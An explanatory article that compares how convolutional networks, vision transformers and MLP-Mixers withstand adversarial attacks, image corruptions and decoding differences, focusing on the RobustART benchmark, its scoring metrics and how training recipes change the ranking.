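# Adversarial, natural and system-noise robustness of convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers

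## The three architectures, the three kinds of noise and how robustness is scored

The robustness of an image classifier is its ability to keep giving the right label when a picture changes in ways that leave its subject recognisable. Researchers mostly measure it on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of the same name and reported that vision transformers and MLP-Mixers withstand deliberate attacks better than convolutional networks of similar size. It also reported that convolutional networks cope better with natural corruptions, such as blur and snow, and with changes in the software that decodes and resizes the picture. Other controlled comparisons contradict this ranking, and some nearly reverse it.

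### One photograph, three networks

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. A classifier has to turn these numbers into 1,000 class scores.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over the image. A filter three pixels wide and three high covers 27 numbers, because each pixel has three colour values. The layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and writes the sum into the matching place of an output map. The filter then moves along and does the same with the same 27 weights. A layer has many filters, each with its own map (a "channel"), and the next layer slides its filters over the whole stack of maps. One value in the first layer's output depends on a 3 × 3 window of the image; after a second such layer the window is 5 × 5. The network therefore combines information from distant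 parts of the image only gradually, over many layers. Most CNNs speed this up by shrinking the maps as they go deeper, while also adding channels.

A CNN's design builds in two assumptions before training. The first, locality, is that related pixels lie close together. The second, translation equivariance, is that if a dog in a photograph moves to the right, the filter's response moves to the right with it. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a CNN has these assumptions in every layer, while their vision transformer (ViT) largely drops them.

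A ViT cuts the photograph into square patches that do not overlap. For height $H$, width $W$ and patches of $P$ pixels a side, the number of patches is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196.$$

Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix shared by all patches turns into a vector called a token. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token to mark its place in the sequence. It also puts an extra token at the front, whose final state feeds the classifier.

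Self-attention then mixes the tokens. From every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by its own learned matrix. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all tokens, converts the results into positive weights that sum to one, and forms the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of a key,

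$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

An image split into 197 tokens has 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights, and ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, computes twelve such sets in parallel in every layer. The top left corner of the image can therefore influence the bottom right corner in the first layer, and the weights differ for each image. After attention, a small network of two fully connected layers (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) processes each token separately.

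Very little in the ViT's design is specific to images. Its position embeddings initially carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn all spatial relations from data. As a result, the ViTs that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets, the standard family of CNNs. After pretraining on 14 to 300 million images, ViTs approached or beat the best CNNs.

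The MLP-Mixer, which Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, proposed a few months later, keeps the patches and drops the attention. In the version known as Mixer-B/16 ("B" for the base size, 16 for the patch width) the photograph becomes a table $\mathbf{X}$ with 196 rows, one per patch, and 768 columns, one per channel. Each layer works on the table twice:

$$\mathbf{U} = \mathbf{X} + \text{MLP}_{\text{token}}\big(\text{LN}(\mathbf{X})^\top\big)^\top$$

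$$\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{U} + \text{MLP}_{\text{channel}}\big(\text{LN}(\mathbf{U})\big)$$

Here LN is a rescaling step, $\top$ swaps rows and columns, and each MLP processes its input one row at a time. The first line, token mixing, takes one column, which holds the value of one channel at all 196 patches, and passes it through an MLP that widens it to 384 numbers and returns 196. The second line, channel mixing, does the same to a row, which holds all 768 channels of a single patch. Token mixing connects any patch with any other in one step, as attention does, but its weights are fixed after training and do not depend on the image.

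The Mixer applies the same channel-mixing weights to every patch, so that step treats all positions alike. Its token mixing does not favour neighbouring patches. Tolstikhin and colleagues note that the Mixer can be described as a very special CNN, with one-pixel filters for mixing channels and image-sized filters for mixing patches. Filters that large, however, place few constraints on what the model can learn. The Mixer overfits even more readily than the ViT. When Tolstikhin and colleagues trained Mixer-B/16 on ImageNet from scratch, it reached 76.44% accuracy, about 3 points below the corresponding ViT, although the two had nearly the same training loss.

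### Adversarial, natural and system noise

Adversarial noise is a change to an image that an attacker computes to make a particular model misclassify it. The attacker might change each colour value in a photograph of a cat by at most two steps out of 255, which a person would not notice, and choose the changes so that the model classifies the photograph as "candle".

Natural noise includes fog, motion blur, frost on the lens and unusual viewpoints, such as a dragonfly photographed from an odd angle. People can usually see it, and it isn't designed to fool the model.

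System noise comes from software. For example, an engineer might train a network on photographs that the Python library Pillow has decoded and shrunk with bilinear interpolation, then deploy it in a product that decodes them with FFmpeg and resizes them with nearest-neighbour interpolation. The same photograph would look unchanged, but the network would receive slightly different pixel values.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference between natural and adversarial robustness in terms of averages and minima. For a classifier $f$, a picture $x$ with true label $y$, and a set $C$ of corruptions, corruption robustness is

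$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x)) = y)\big],$$

the average accuracy over corruptions. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that remains under the worst small perturbation. A high average is quite compatible with a terrible minimum, so there is no contradiction in a design that does well on one and badly on the other.

### Budgets and attacks

A perturbation usually counts as "small" if its norm is at most a budget $\epsilon$. An adversarial example is then a picture $x'$ with $f(x') \neq y$ and $\|x - x'\| \leq \epsilon$. The choice of norm determines which changes the attacker may make to the picture.

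Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attack may change every colour value by up to $\epsilon$. RobustART sets $\epsilon$ to 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. The smallest is half a colour step, a change too small to record in the 8-bit files that usually store images.

The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.5/255 in all 150,528 values has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.76. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 could change a single colour value by half its range. There is therefore no simple way to convert a result under one norm into a result under the other.

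The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the cheapest common attack. It computes the gradient of the model's loss $L$ with respect to the picture and moves every colour value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

The appendix to RobustART describes a variant that steps towards the class to which the model gives the lowest probability.

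Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves the picture back within the budget if it has gone outside. Tang and colleagues run 20 steps of $3\epsilon/40$ each from a random starting point. The steps add up to $1.5\epsilon$, more than enough to get from the original picture to the limit of the budget.

PGD can still fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness, such as a badly chosen step size or an unsuitable loss function. AutoAttack addresses this by combining two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes with two different kinds of attack, FAB and Square Attack. It has no settings for the experimenter to tune. If a model looks strong under FGSM but weak under AutoAttack, the AutoAttack figure is more reliable, because FGSM can fail to find adversarial examples that exist.

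Some attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's (C&W) and DeepFool, look for the smallest change to an image that produces an error. Experimenters report the length of that change, so a larger number means a more robust model.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker has access to. In a white-box attack, such as FGSM or PGD in their basic form, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit pictures and look at the output. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) includes the Boundary Attack, a black-box attack that needs only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on their own model, without querying the target, and then tries them on the target. Universal perturbations are single patterns that cause errors on many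 different pictures.

### The test sets for natural noise

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs. They fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather, and "digital" faults such as JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph appears in 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the set to test networks on corruptions they had not seen in training, so they asked that nobody train on these 15.

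ImageNet-P measures the stability of a model's predictions. It turns a photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames with tiny changes, such as a shift of one pixel at a time or a slow tilt. The score is the flip probability, which is the share of frames at which the predicted class changes from the previous frame. For random noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. RobustART reports the negative of the mean flip probability. The score doesn't depend on correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score.

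ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 of the ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, deleted those that a pair of ResNet-50 classifiers got right, and picked clear images from the remainder by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter and 80 ended up in the set. The score is plain accuracy. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of these classes, but DenseNet-121, a CNN not used in the filtering, scores around 2% on ImageNet-A. The researchers estimate that people score about 90% on it.

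That filter can bias comparisons between architectures, because ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A by construction and is also the CNN that researchers most often compare with transformers. The DenseNet result shows that the images are hard for other networks too, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The 2,000 pictures in ImageNet-O belong to none of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues took them from the full ImageNet collection, which has about 22,000 classes, and kept those that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence. For example, a Tyrannosaurus could be mistaken for a triceratops, which is one of those classes. A good model should be less confident on these pictures than on ordinary ones. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) when the model's highest class probability is used to tell the two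 apart. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for models trained on the full collection, and many published ViTs were trained on it.

### How the scores work

RobustART defines adversarial robustness (AR) against one attack $a$ on a data set $\mathbb{D}$ as

$$\text{AR}(f,a,\mathbb{D}) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(f(x_i)=y_i)\cdot\mathbf{1}\big(f(a(x_i,y_i,f))=y_i\big)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(f(x_i)=y_i)},$$

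where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words: of the pictures the model classified correctly to begin with, the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose one model gets 800 of 1,000 clean pictures right and 400 under attack, and another gets 600 right and 360 under attack. The first scores 50% and the second 60%, although the first labels more attacked pictures correctly. Benz and colleagues count differently. Their attack success rate includes pictures that the model misclassified before anyone touched them, so a model with low clean accuracy starts at a disadvantage.

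Worst-case attack robustness (WCAR) extends AR to a set $\mathbb{A}$ of attacks:

$$\text{WCAR}(f,\mathbb{A},\mathbb{D}) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(f(x_i)=y_i)\cdot\prod_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\mathbf{1}\big(f(a(x_i,y_i,f))=y_i\big)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(f(x_i)=y_i)}.$$

The product is 1 only if the model classifies the picture correctly under every attack. If two attacks each cause errors on 30 of 100 pictures, WCAR is 70% when they affect the same 30 and 40% when they have none in common. Tang and colleagues call WCAR a lower bound on robustness, but this holds only for the attacks in the set, since other attacks could push the true figure lower.

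For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to stop the hardest corruptions from dominating the total, so they divided by the errors of AlexNet, an early CNN. With $E^f_{s,c}$ the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better.

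mCE measures a model's error relative to AlexNet's, though it is easily confused with an ordinary error rate. Benz and colleagues report an average accuracy of 39.17% on ImageNet-C for a standard ResNet-50. Its ordinary error rate is therefore 60.83%, about 16 points below its mCE of 76.70. The two figures are consistent if AlexNet misclassifies roughly 79% of the corrupted images, since 60.83 is about 77% of 79.

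The confusion affects RobustART itself. It defines its ImageNet-C score as 1 − mCE, which would be about 23 for a standard ResNet-50, but it reports 41.4. That is close to the 39.17% accuracy that Benz and colleagues measured, so RobustART's ImageNet-C numbers are probably plain average accuracies, which are not comparable with another study's mCE.

A model may also have a lower mCE only because it is more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing the model's result by AlexNet's. By that measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

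For system noise, RobustART takes the model's accuracy under each combination of decoder and resizing method in a test set called ImageNet-S. With $A$ the set of those accuracies and $\sigma$ their standard deviation,

$$\text{NSD} = -\sigma(A).$$

NSD stands for negative standard deviation, and zero is the best possible value. RobustART's ViT-B/16 has an NSD of −0.652, which means its accuracy typically varies by about two thirds of a percentage point. NSD ignores the level of accuracy, so a model that was right 10% of the time under every decoder would score zero.

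### What else differs between two models

A comparison of a CNN with a transformer can confound architecture with model size, training recipe and pretraining data. Size is the easiest to check, but models with similar names can differ in size. ViT-Base has 86 million parameters, while Mixer-B/16, also a "base" model, has 59 million. Pretraining data is harder to equalise when using models that other people have released. Benz and colleagues' main ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the full collection of 14 million images, and then trained on the smaller ImageNet subset, while their standard ResNets were trained only on that subset. They acknowledge that with public models it is nearly impossible to rule out every factor other than architecture.

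The recipe has the most parts. These six come up again and again:

- SGD, stochastic gradient descent, subtracts from each weight its gradient times a learning rate, usually with some momentum from earlier steps.
- AdamW adapts the step size for each weight to the recent history of its gradients, and shrinks the weights towards zero in a separate operation.
- RandAugment distorts every training picture with a few randomly chosen operations, among them changes of brightness and contrast, which are also two of the corruptions in ImageNet-C.
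- Mixup blends two training pictures, and their labels, in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and splits the label according to area.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training.

Tang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in the early literature to differences in training recipes, because the ViTs in those studies had typically been trained with heavy augmentation and the CNNs had not. They therefore trained every model with the same plain augmentation for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). They used SGD for the CNNs but had to use AdamW for the transformers and Mixers, which fail to train properly with SGD. ViTs and Mixers also overfit on ImageNet without strong regularisation, so a plain recipe hurts them more than it hurts CNNs.

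## The RobustART ranking of 49 architectures

Tang and colleagues trained 49 published network designs on the 1,000-class ImageNet and ran the same tests on all of them. The CNNs range from light networks for phones, such as MobileNetV2, to WideResNet-101, a ResNet with extra channels in its layers. The transformers include ViT, DeiT and Swin, and the MLP-Mixers form the third family. The researchers also examined more than 1,200 networks from neural architecture search, in which a program varies a design's dimensions, but the ranking of the three families covers only the 49 designs made by people.

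All the networks trained for 100 epochs on images that were randomly cropped, flipped horizontally and altered slightly in colour, without RandAugment, Mixup or CutMix. They also trained with label smoothing of 0.1, which lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to about 0.9 and shares the remainder among all the classes. The colour changes gave every network the same limited exposure to two of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The only planned difference between the families was the optimiser.

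Under these rules, DeiT is trained without its usual recipe. This makes it close to an ordinary ViT, because DeiT's designers changed ViT's training recipe much more than its network.

The researchers then tested each trained network against nine attacks at budgets of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. The toolkit that accompanies *RobustART* includes FGSM, AutoAttack, PGD under three different norms and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which resembles PGD but keeps part of the direction of its earlier steps. The researchers used ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O to test robustness to natural noise, and ImageNet-S to test robustness to system noise.

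### The order of the three families

Tang and colleagues give two orderings for networks of comparable size:

| Type of noise | Most robust | Middle | Least robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | CNNs | Transformers | MLP-Mixers |
| System | CNNs | Transformers | MLP-Mixers |
| Adversarial | Transformers | MLP-Mixers | CNNs |

Transformers do better than Mixers on all three types of noise, while CNNs rank first on natural noise and last on adversarial noise. If patches alone made a network resistant to attack, transformers and Mixers should do about equally well against it. The transformers' lead suggests that attention, or something that comes with it, also matters.

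The condition about size matters because larger networks of the same family tend to be more robust. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 networks and scored them on ImageNet-C as 100 minus mCE. ResNet-50 (24 million parameters) scored 23.3, ResNet-101 (42 million) scored 29.6 and ResNet-152 (57 million) scored 30.7. Anyone who compared ResNet-50 with a transformer three times its size could mistake an effect of size for an effect of attention.

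Tang and colleagues found that larger versions of some light-weight designs were no more robust than smaller ones. In an earlier abstract of *RobustART*, which appears in the project's README, they made the stronger claim that larger versions of EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 were less robust.

The wording of the main result changed too. The README covers 44 architectures, and its abstract gives the ranking for networks "with comparable sizes". The last revision of *RobustART*, from January 2022, covers 49 architectures and adds a second condition, "aligned training settings". The order of CNNs, transformers and Mixers stayed the same, but the later abstract supports it only for one particular kind of training, so it can't be assumed to hold for networks trained differently.

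The work of Tang and colleagues does not seem to have been published in a journal or at a conference. The dblp computer science bibliography lists it only as a 2021 preprint. In the *RobustART* README, the developers link to a public leaderboard and promise continued additions, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it. *EasyRobust* (2025), which introduces a newer toolkit for training and testing robust vision models, includes the project in a survey of existing software. The ranking covers designs from 2021 and earlier.

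### How quickly the adversarial lead disappears

For ViT-B/16, Tang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 66.662% and a WCAR of 22.259% at the smallest budget. At the middle budget WCAR is 0.063%, and at the largest it is zero. On the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, which researchers use for testing, these percentages correspond to the following counts:

| Attack budget | WCAR of ViT-B/16 | Photographs still correct after every attack | Share of all 50,000 |
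|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 33,331 | 66.7% |
| 0.5/255 | 22.259% | about 7,419 | 14.8% |
| 2/255 | 0.063% | about 21 | 0.04% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

At a budget of 2/255, the ViT classifies only 21 photographs correctly, so a CNN could get at most 21 fewer right. For worst-case robustness, then, the claim that "transformers are more robust" applies only to the 0.5/255 budget.

That budget is an odd one to rely on, because ordinary image files can't record half a colour step. The attack works only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers directly into the network. The smallest change an ordinary image file can record is 1/255, which lies between two of the benchmark's budgets. The ViT's WCAR falls from 22% to almost nothing somewhere between those two budgets, and the published scores don't show where.

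The lead is small compared with the effect of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues report that an adversarially trained Swin keeps above 60% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, eight times the budget at which the ordinarily trained ViT keeps 22%. By that standard, all the ordinarily trained networks in the ranking are fragile, and their order reflects how soon they fail as the changes grow.

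The order can also reverse from one budget to the next. Under PGD at 0.5/255, DeiT is more robust than ResNeXt, a CNN that divides its filters into groups. At 2/255, ResNeXt is more robust than DeiT. Tang and colleagues report this reversal themselves. To see how it can happen, let $\rho_i$ be the smallest budget with which an attack succeeds on picture $i$. For a network that classifies $n$ pictures correctly before the attack, robustness at budget $\epsilon$ is

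$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(\rho_i > \epsilon).$$

$R$ can only fall as $\epsilon$ grows, but it may fall at different points for two networks, so which one is more robust can depend on the budget. Suppose two networks each classify 100 pictures correctly. The first has 40 pictures with $\rho_i$ between 0.5/255 and 2/255 and one above 2/255, while the second has 20 and three in the same ranges. At the small budget, the first network still classifies 41 pictures correctly and the second 23. At the middle budget, the first classifies one correctly and the second three.

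For this reason Liu and colleagues argue against ranking networks at single budgets. They search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image and plot accuracy against budget as a continuous curve. Tang and colleagues had found transformers more robust than CNNs, while Mahmood and colleagues, also in 2021, had found no additional robustness in transformers. Liu and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the different budgets. The ViT-B/16 results make that explanation plausible, since an ordinary ViT would show hardly any robustness in a study that used only budgets of 2/255 and above. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training recipes and pretraining data also differ between studies.

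### When two attacks disagree

The choice of attack can also change which architecture is more robust. Tang and colleagues found that ViT does better than ResNet under AutoAttack but worse under FGSM. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so its result should count for more, but the reversal still needs an explanation.

FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss around the picture. For a small change $\delta$,

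$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x)^\top \delta.$$

Among all changes that move no colour value by more than $\epsilon$, the right-hand side is largest for $\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$, which is the FGSM step. FGSM is therefore nearly the best attack available if the loss is close to linear within the budget. If the loss curves sharply, the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the loss at the end of the step, and the network may classify the FGSM image correctly even though a better adversarial example lies close by. An attack with many steps has a good chance of finding that example because it recomputes the gradient along the way.

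Tang and colleagues would see this pattern if the ResNet's loss surface were more curved than the ViT's, but the two scores can't prove that it is without a measurement of the curvature. Their FGSM variant, which targets the class the network considers least likely, could also explain the pattern. Reaching one distant class in a single small step is harder than reaching any wrong class, and the difficulty may vary between networks. On either explanation, the FGSM result is weak evidence of how many adversarial examples exist, and it shouldn't count much against the ViT.

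### Swin, WideResNet and RepVGG

Architectures within a family can differ greatly. Swin is a transformer, but in the results of Tang and colleagues it behaves like a CNN. It computes attention within small windows, which gives it a CNN-like bias toward nearby pixels, and it merges patches as the network gets deeper, which gradually shrinks the feature map as in a CNN. If Swin belongs with the CNNs on robustness, then "transformer" is too broad a category for the ranking, and some more specific feature of ViT and DeiT must account for their results.

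Swin's results also indicate that AdamW alone does not produce the adversarial robustness results of ViT and DeiT. All the CNNs were trained with SGD and all the transformers and Mixers with AdamW, so the optimiser could have explained the split between them, but Swin followed the CNN pattern despite being trained with AdamW. AdamW could still contribute to the results of ViT and DeiT, and training a CNN with AdamW under otherwise identical conditions would test this more directly.

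Among the CNNs, Tang and colleagues highlight WideResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3. RepVGG trains with several parallel branches in each layer, then merges them into a single filter, which makes inference fast. The two networks are almost equal in size and clean accuracy, but WideResNet-101 has a WCAR of 9.6% and RepVGG-B3 has a WCAR of 4.1%. Scores of this size for ordinary networks were almost certainly measured at the smallest attack budget.

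On that assumption, ViT-B/16's score of 22.3% is 2.3 times that of WideResNet-101, which in turn scores 2.3 times as high as RepVGG-B3. The relative gap between the two large CNNs is therefore as big as the gap between the better one and the ViT, although it is smaller in percentage points (5.5 against 12.7). The family ranking would help somewhat in choosing a network to resist tiny attacks, but a user who treated all CNNs as equivalent would lose a good deal of robustness.

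### Is a common recipe a fair recipe?

Tang and colleagues argue that architectures are comparable only when their training is aligned. Suppose a DeiT is trained with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, and a ResNet with crops and flips. If the DeiT does better on ImageNet-C, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from attention and how much from training on distorted images. Using the same augmentation for both removes this confound. A simple augmentation recipe also keeps the training images fairly unlike the test corruptions.

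The plain recipe, with its weak regularisation, trains the transformers poorly. ViT-B/16 reaches a clean accuracy of 66.7%, while ResNet-50, which is less than a third of its size, reaches 76.3% with the same training. The comparison therefore shows which network works best with simple training, but it is less informative about which would be more robust if each were trained competently.

In a related objection, Liu and colleagues call the aligned settings the benchmark's main limitation, because under these settings it includes no state-of-the-art networks. The objection is fair if the benchmark is meant as a guide to the best available models. It is weaker as a criticism of the experiment itself, since Tang and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of architecture, and a controlled experiment can use networks that nobody would deploy.

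The gap in clean accuracy distorts the ranking on natural noise more. The ImageNet-C score in RobustART appears to be accuracy over all corrupted pictures, so a network that misclassifies a clean picture usually loses points for its corrupted versions too. The ResNet-50 in the benchmark scores 41.4 on ImageNet-C, which is 54% of its clean accuracy. If ViT-B/16 also kept 54% of its clean accuracy, it would score about 36, five points below the ResNet-50, even though corruption had reduced both networks' accuracy by the same proportion.

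AR and WCAR have no such penalty, since they exclude images that the network misclassified before the attack. A ViT may even benefit slightly from its low clean accuracy, because the images that a weaker network classifies correctly are probably the easier ones. This difference in scoring shifts the results toward the published ranking, because it lowers transformers' scores on natural noise but not on adversarial noise.

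At the smallest attack budget, half a colour step, ViT-B/16 still classifies 14.8% of all 50,000 photographs correctly. ResNet-50, which has higher clean accuracy, would match that with a WCAR of only 19.4%, so the scoring method favours ViT-B/16 by about three points in this comparison. The scoring can't account for the ViT's lead over WideResNet-101, which has a WCAR of 9.6%. Even if WideResNet-101 had classified every clean photograph correctly, it would classify only 9.6% of all photographs correctly after the attacks, so the ViT's advantage over this CNN at this budget is real, whatever its cause.

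The ranking on natural noise is less certain. Liu and colleagues tested a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 with almost the same clean accuracy (75.8% and 75.9%). Their ViT-B's clean accuracy was nine points higher than that of the ViT-B in RobustART. On ImageNet-C, it scored 34.3 (as 100 minus mCE) and the ResNet-50 scored 23.3, the opposite of the order in RobustART. ResNet-152 also scored lower than the ViT-B, at 30.7, despite a higher clean accuracy of 78.2%.

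The same two networks compare differently on some other kinds of unusual images. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects with unfamiliar backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, ResNet-50 scored 17.9% and ViT-B 13.2%. ResNet-50 also led on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks, cartoons and other renditions, by 35.4% to 32.8%. ViT-B led on ImageNet-A by 11.4% to 0.1%, but the makers of that set had excluded pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

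These figures can't replace the ranking of Tang and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues took most of their ordinarily trained networks from other people and didn't equalise the training recipes. Their ViT-B is also more than three times as large as their ResNet-50. A Wide-ResNet-50 with 66 million parameters, closer in size to the ViT, reached 81.5% on clean pictures and 40.4 on ImageNet-C, better than the ViT on both. The comparison does show that ViTs' low ranking on corrupted pictures is not a fixed property of the design, since the same architecture could gain nine points of clean accuracy without extra data.

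Tuning the recipe for each family separately would bring back the differences in training that Tang and colleagues set out to avoid. A well-tuned ViT would have trained on augmented images that prepare it for ImageNet-C, while a plainly trained CNN would not. But no single recipe is neutral between the families. It would be more informative to change one part of the training at a time and check whether the ranking of the families stays the same.

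## How RobustART's results change with training

The 49-model ranking uses nearly the same training recipe throughout, so it can't show how much the order depends on that recipe. Tang and colleagues also varied the training while keeping the network fixed, testing more than ten techniques, including extra training data, augmentation, dropout, label smoothing and different optimisers. On ImageNet-C, some of these changes affect results more than the choice between a CNN and a transformer.

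### ImageNet-C scores under different recipes

All scores below come from *RobustART*, and higher is better. "Plain" means the common training recipe used in the 49-model ranking. The full ViT recipe uses the stronger augmentation and regularisation that transformers are normally trained with.

| Network | Training | ImageNet-C score | Difference from plain ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain | 41.4 | – |
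| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k pretraining | 42.7 | +1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain | 30.0 | −11.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Dropout | 40.5 | −0.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Full ViT recipe | 41.5 | +0.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k pretraining | 50.2 | +8.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Plain | 26.6 | −14.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 | AugMix | 40.3 | −1.1 |

With dropout alone, the ViT gains 10.5 points on corrupted pictures, which closes more than nine tenths of its gap with the plain ResNet. Dropout doesn't alter the training pictures, so the gain didn't come from training on anything that resembled fog or blur. Most of the ViT's deficit therefore came from overfitting under a recipe with too little regularisation.

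AugMix brings the Mixer within about a point of the plain ResNet. It applies several short chains of distortions to a training picture, blends the results, and penalises the network if its predictions for differently distorted versions disagree. AugMix excludes operations that duplicate the ImageNet-C corruptions, but it was designed to improve results on that kind of test. It was first demonstrated on CNNs, so a ResNet trained with it would probably pull ahead of the Mixer again.

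ResNet-50 received neither dropout nor the full ViT recipe. The ViT nearly tied with it under those two treatments, which shows how much the plain recipe had lowered the ViT's results. It doesn't show that the two models would tie if both had the better recipe.

Pretraining gives a fairer comparison, because both networks received it. The ViT gained 20.2 points on natural noise and the ResNet 1.3, which turned the ViT's 11.4-point deficit into a 7.5-point lead and reversed the published order for these two networks. But the ViT is more than three times as large as the ResNet, and a larger network may make better use of 14 million images. Tang and colleagues also found that extra data did not make some light-weight networks more robust.

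Clean accuracy explains part of these changes. Under the plain recipe, the ViT's lower clean accuracy accounts for roughly 5 points of its 11.4-point gap to the ResNet. The rest arises because the ViT keeps only 45% of its clean accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with 54% for the ResNet. Under the full recipe, the ViT's clean accuracy rises to 75.1%, and it keeps 55% of that on corrupted pictures, almost the same share as the ResNet.

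### A second experiment with plain augmentation

Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) provide an independent check in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*. They trained all three types of network on ImageNet alone with basic image preprocessing. They averaged accuracy over 19 corruptions, the usual 15 and four others, so their scores can be compared with one another but not with RobustART's.

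Chen and colleagues' largest standard ResNet, ResNet-152, scored 50.0 on ImageNet-C, against 46.6 for their ViT-B/16 and 33.8 for their Mixer-B/16. RobustART ranked the three architectures in the same order, but here the CNN leads the ViT by only 3.4 points. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and dropout, and they trained ViT-B/16 for 300 epochs, compared with 100 in RobustART. Their ViT reached 74.6% accuracy on clean images, eight points more than RobustART's.

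Among their smaller networks, the advantage of CNNs on natural noise disappears with tuned regularisation, even without strong augmentation. ViT-S/16, with 22 million parameters, scored 46.5 on corrupted pictures, and ResNet-50, with 25 million, scored 44.6. The ResNet was more accurate on clean pictures (76.0% against 74.4%), so clean accuracy doesn't explain the ViT's lead on corrupted ones.

Chen and colleagues then changed the optimiser. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. With weights $w$, a small change $v$ to the weights, and a radius $r$, the objective is

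$$\min_w \max_{\|v\|_2 \leq r} L_{\text{train}}(w+v).$$

At each step, SAM computes the gradient of the loss, moves the weights a distance $r$ in the direction that raises the loss, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. This doubles the computation per step but doesn't change the training images.

| Network | ImageNet-C, ordinary optimiser | ImageNet-C, SAM | Clean accuracy, ordinary optimiser | Clean accuracy, SAM |
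|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.6 | 56.5 | 74.6% | 79.9% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 33.8 | 48.8 | 66.4% | 77.4% |

In this experiment, switching the optimiser to SAM is enough to move the ViT from behind the ResNet to 4.3 points ahead, without extra data or augmented images. The two models have nearly the same clean accuracy. The Mixer gains the most from SAM but stays behind.

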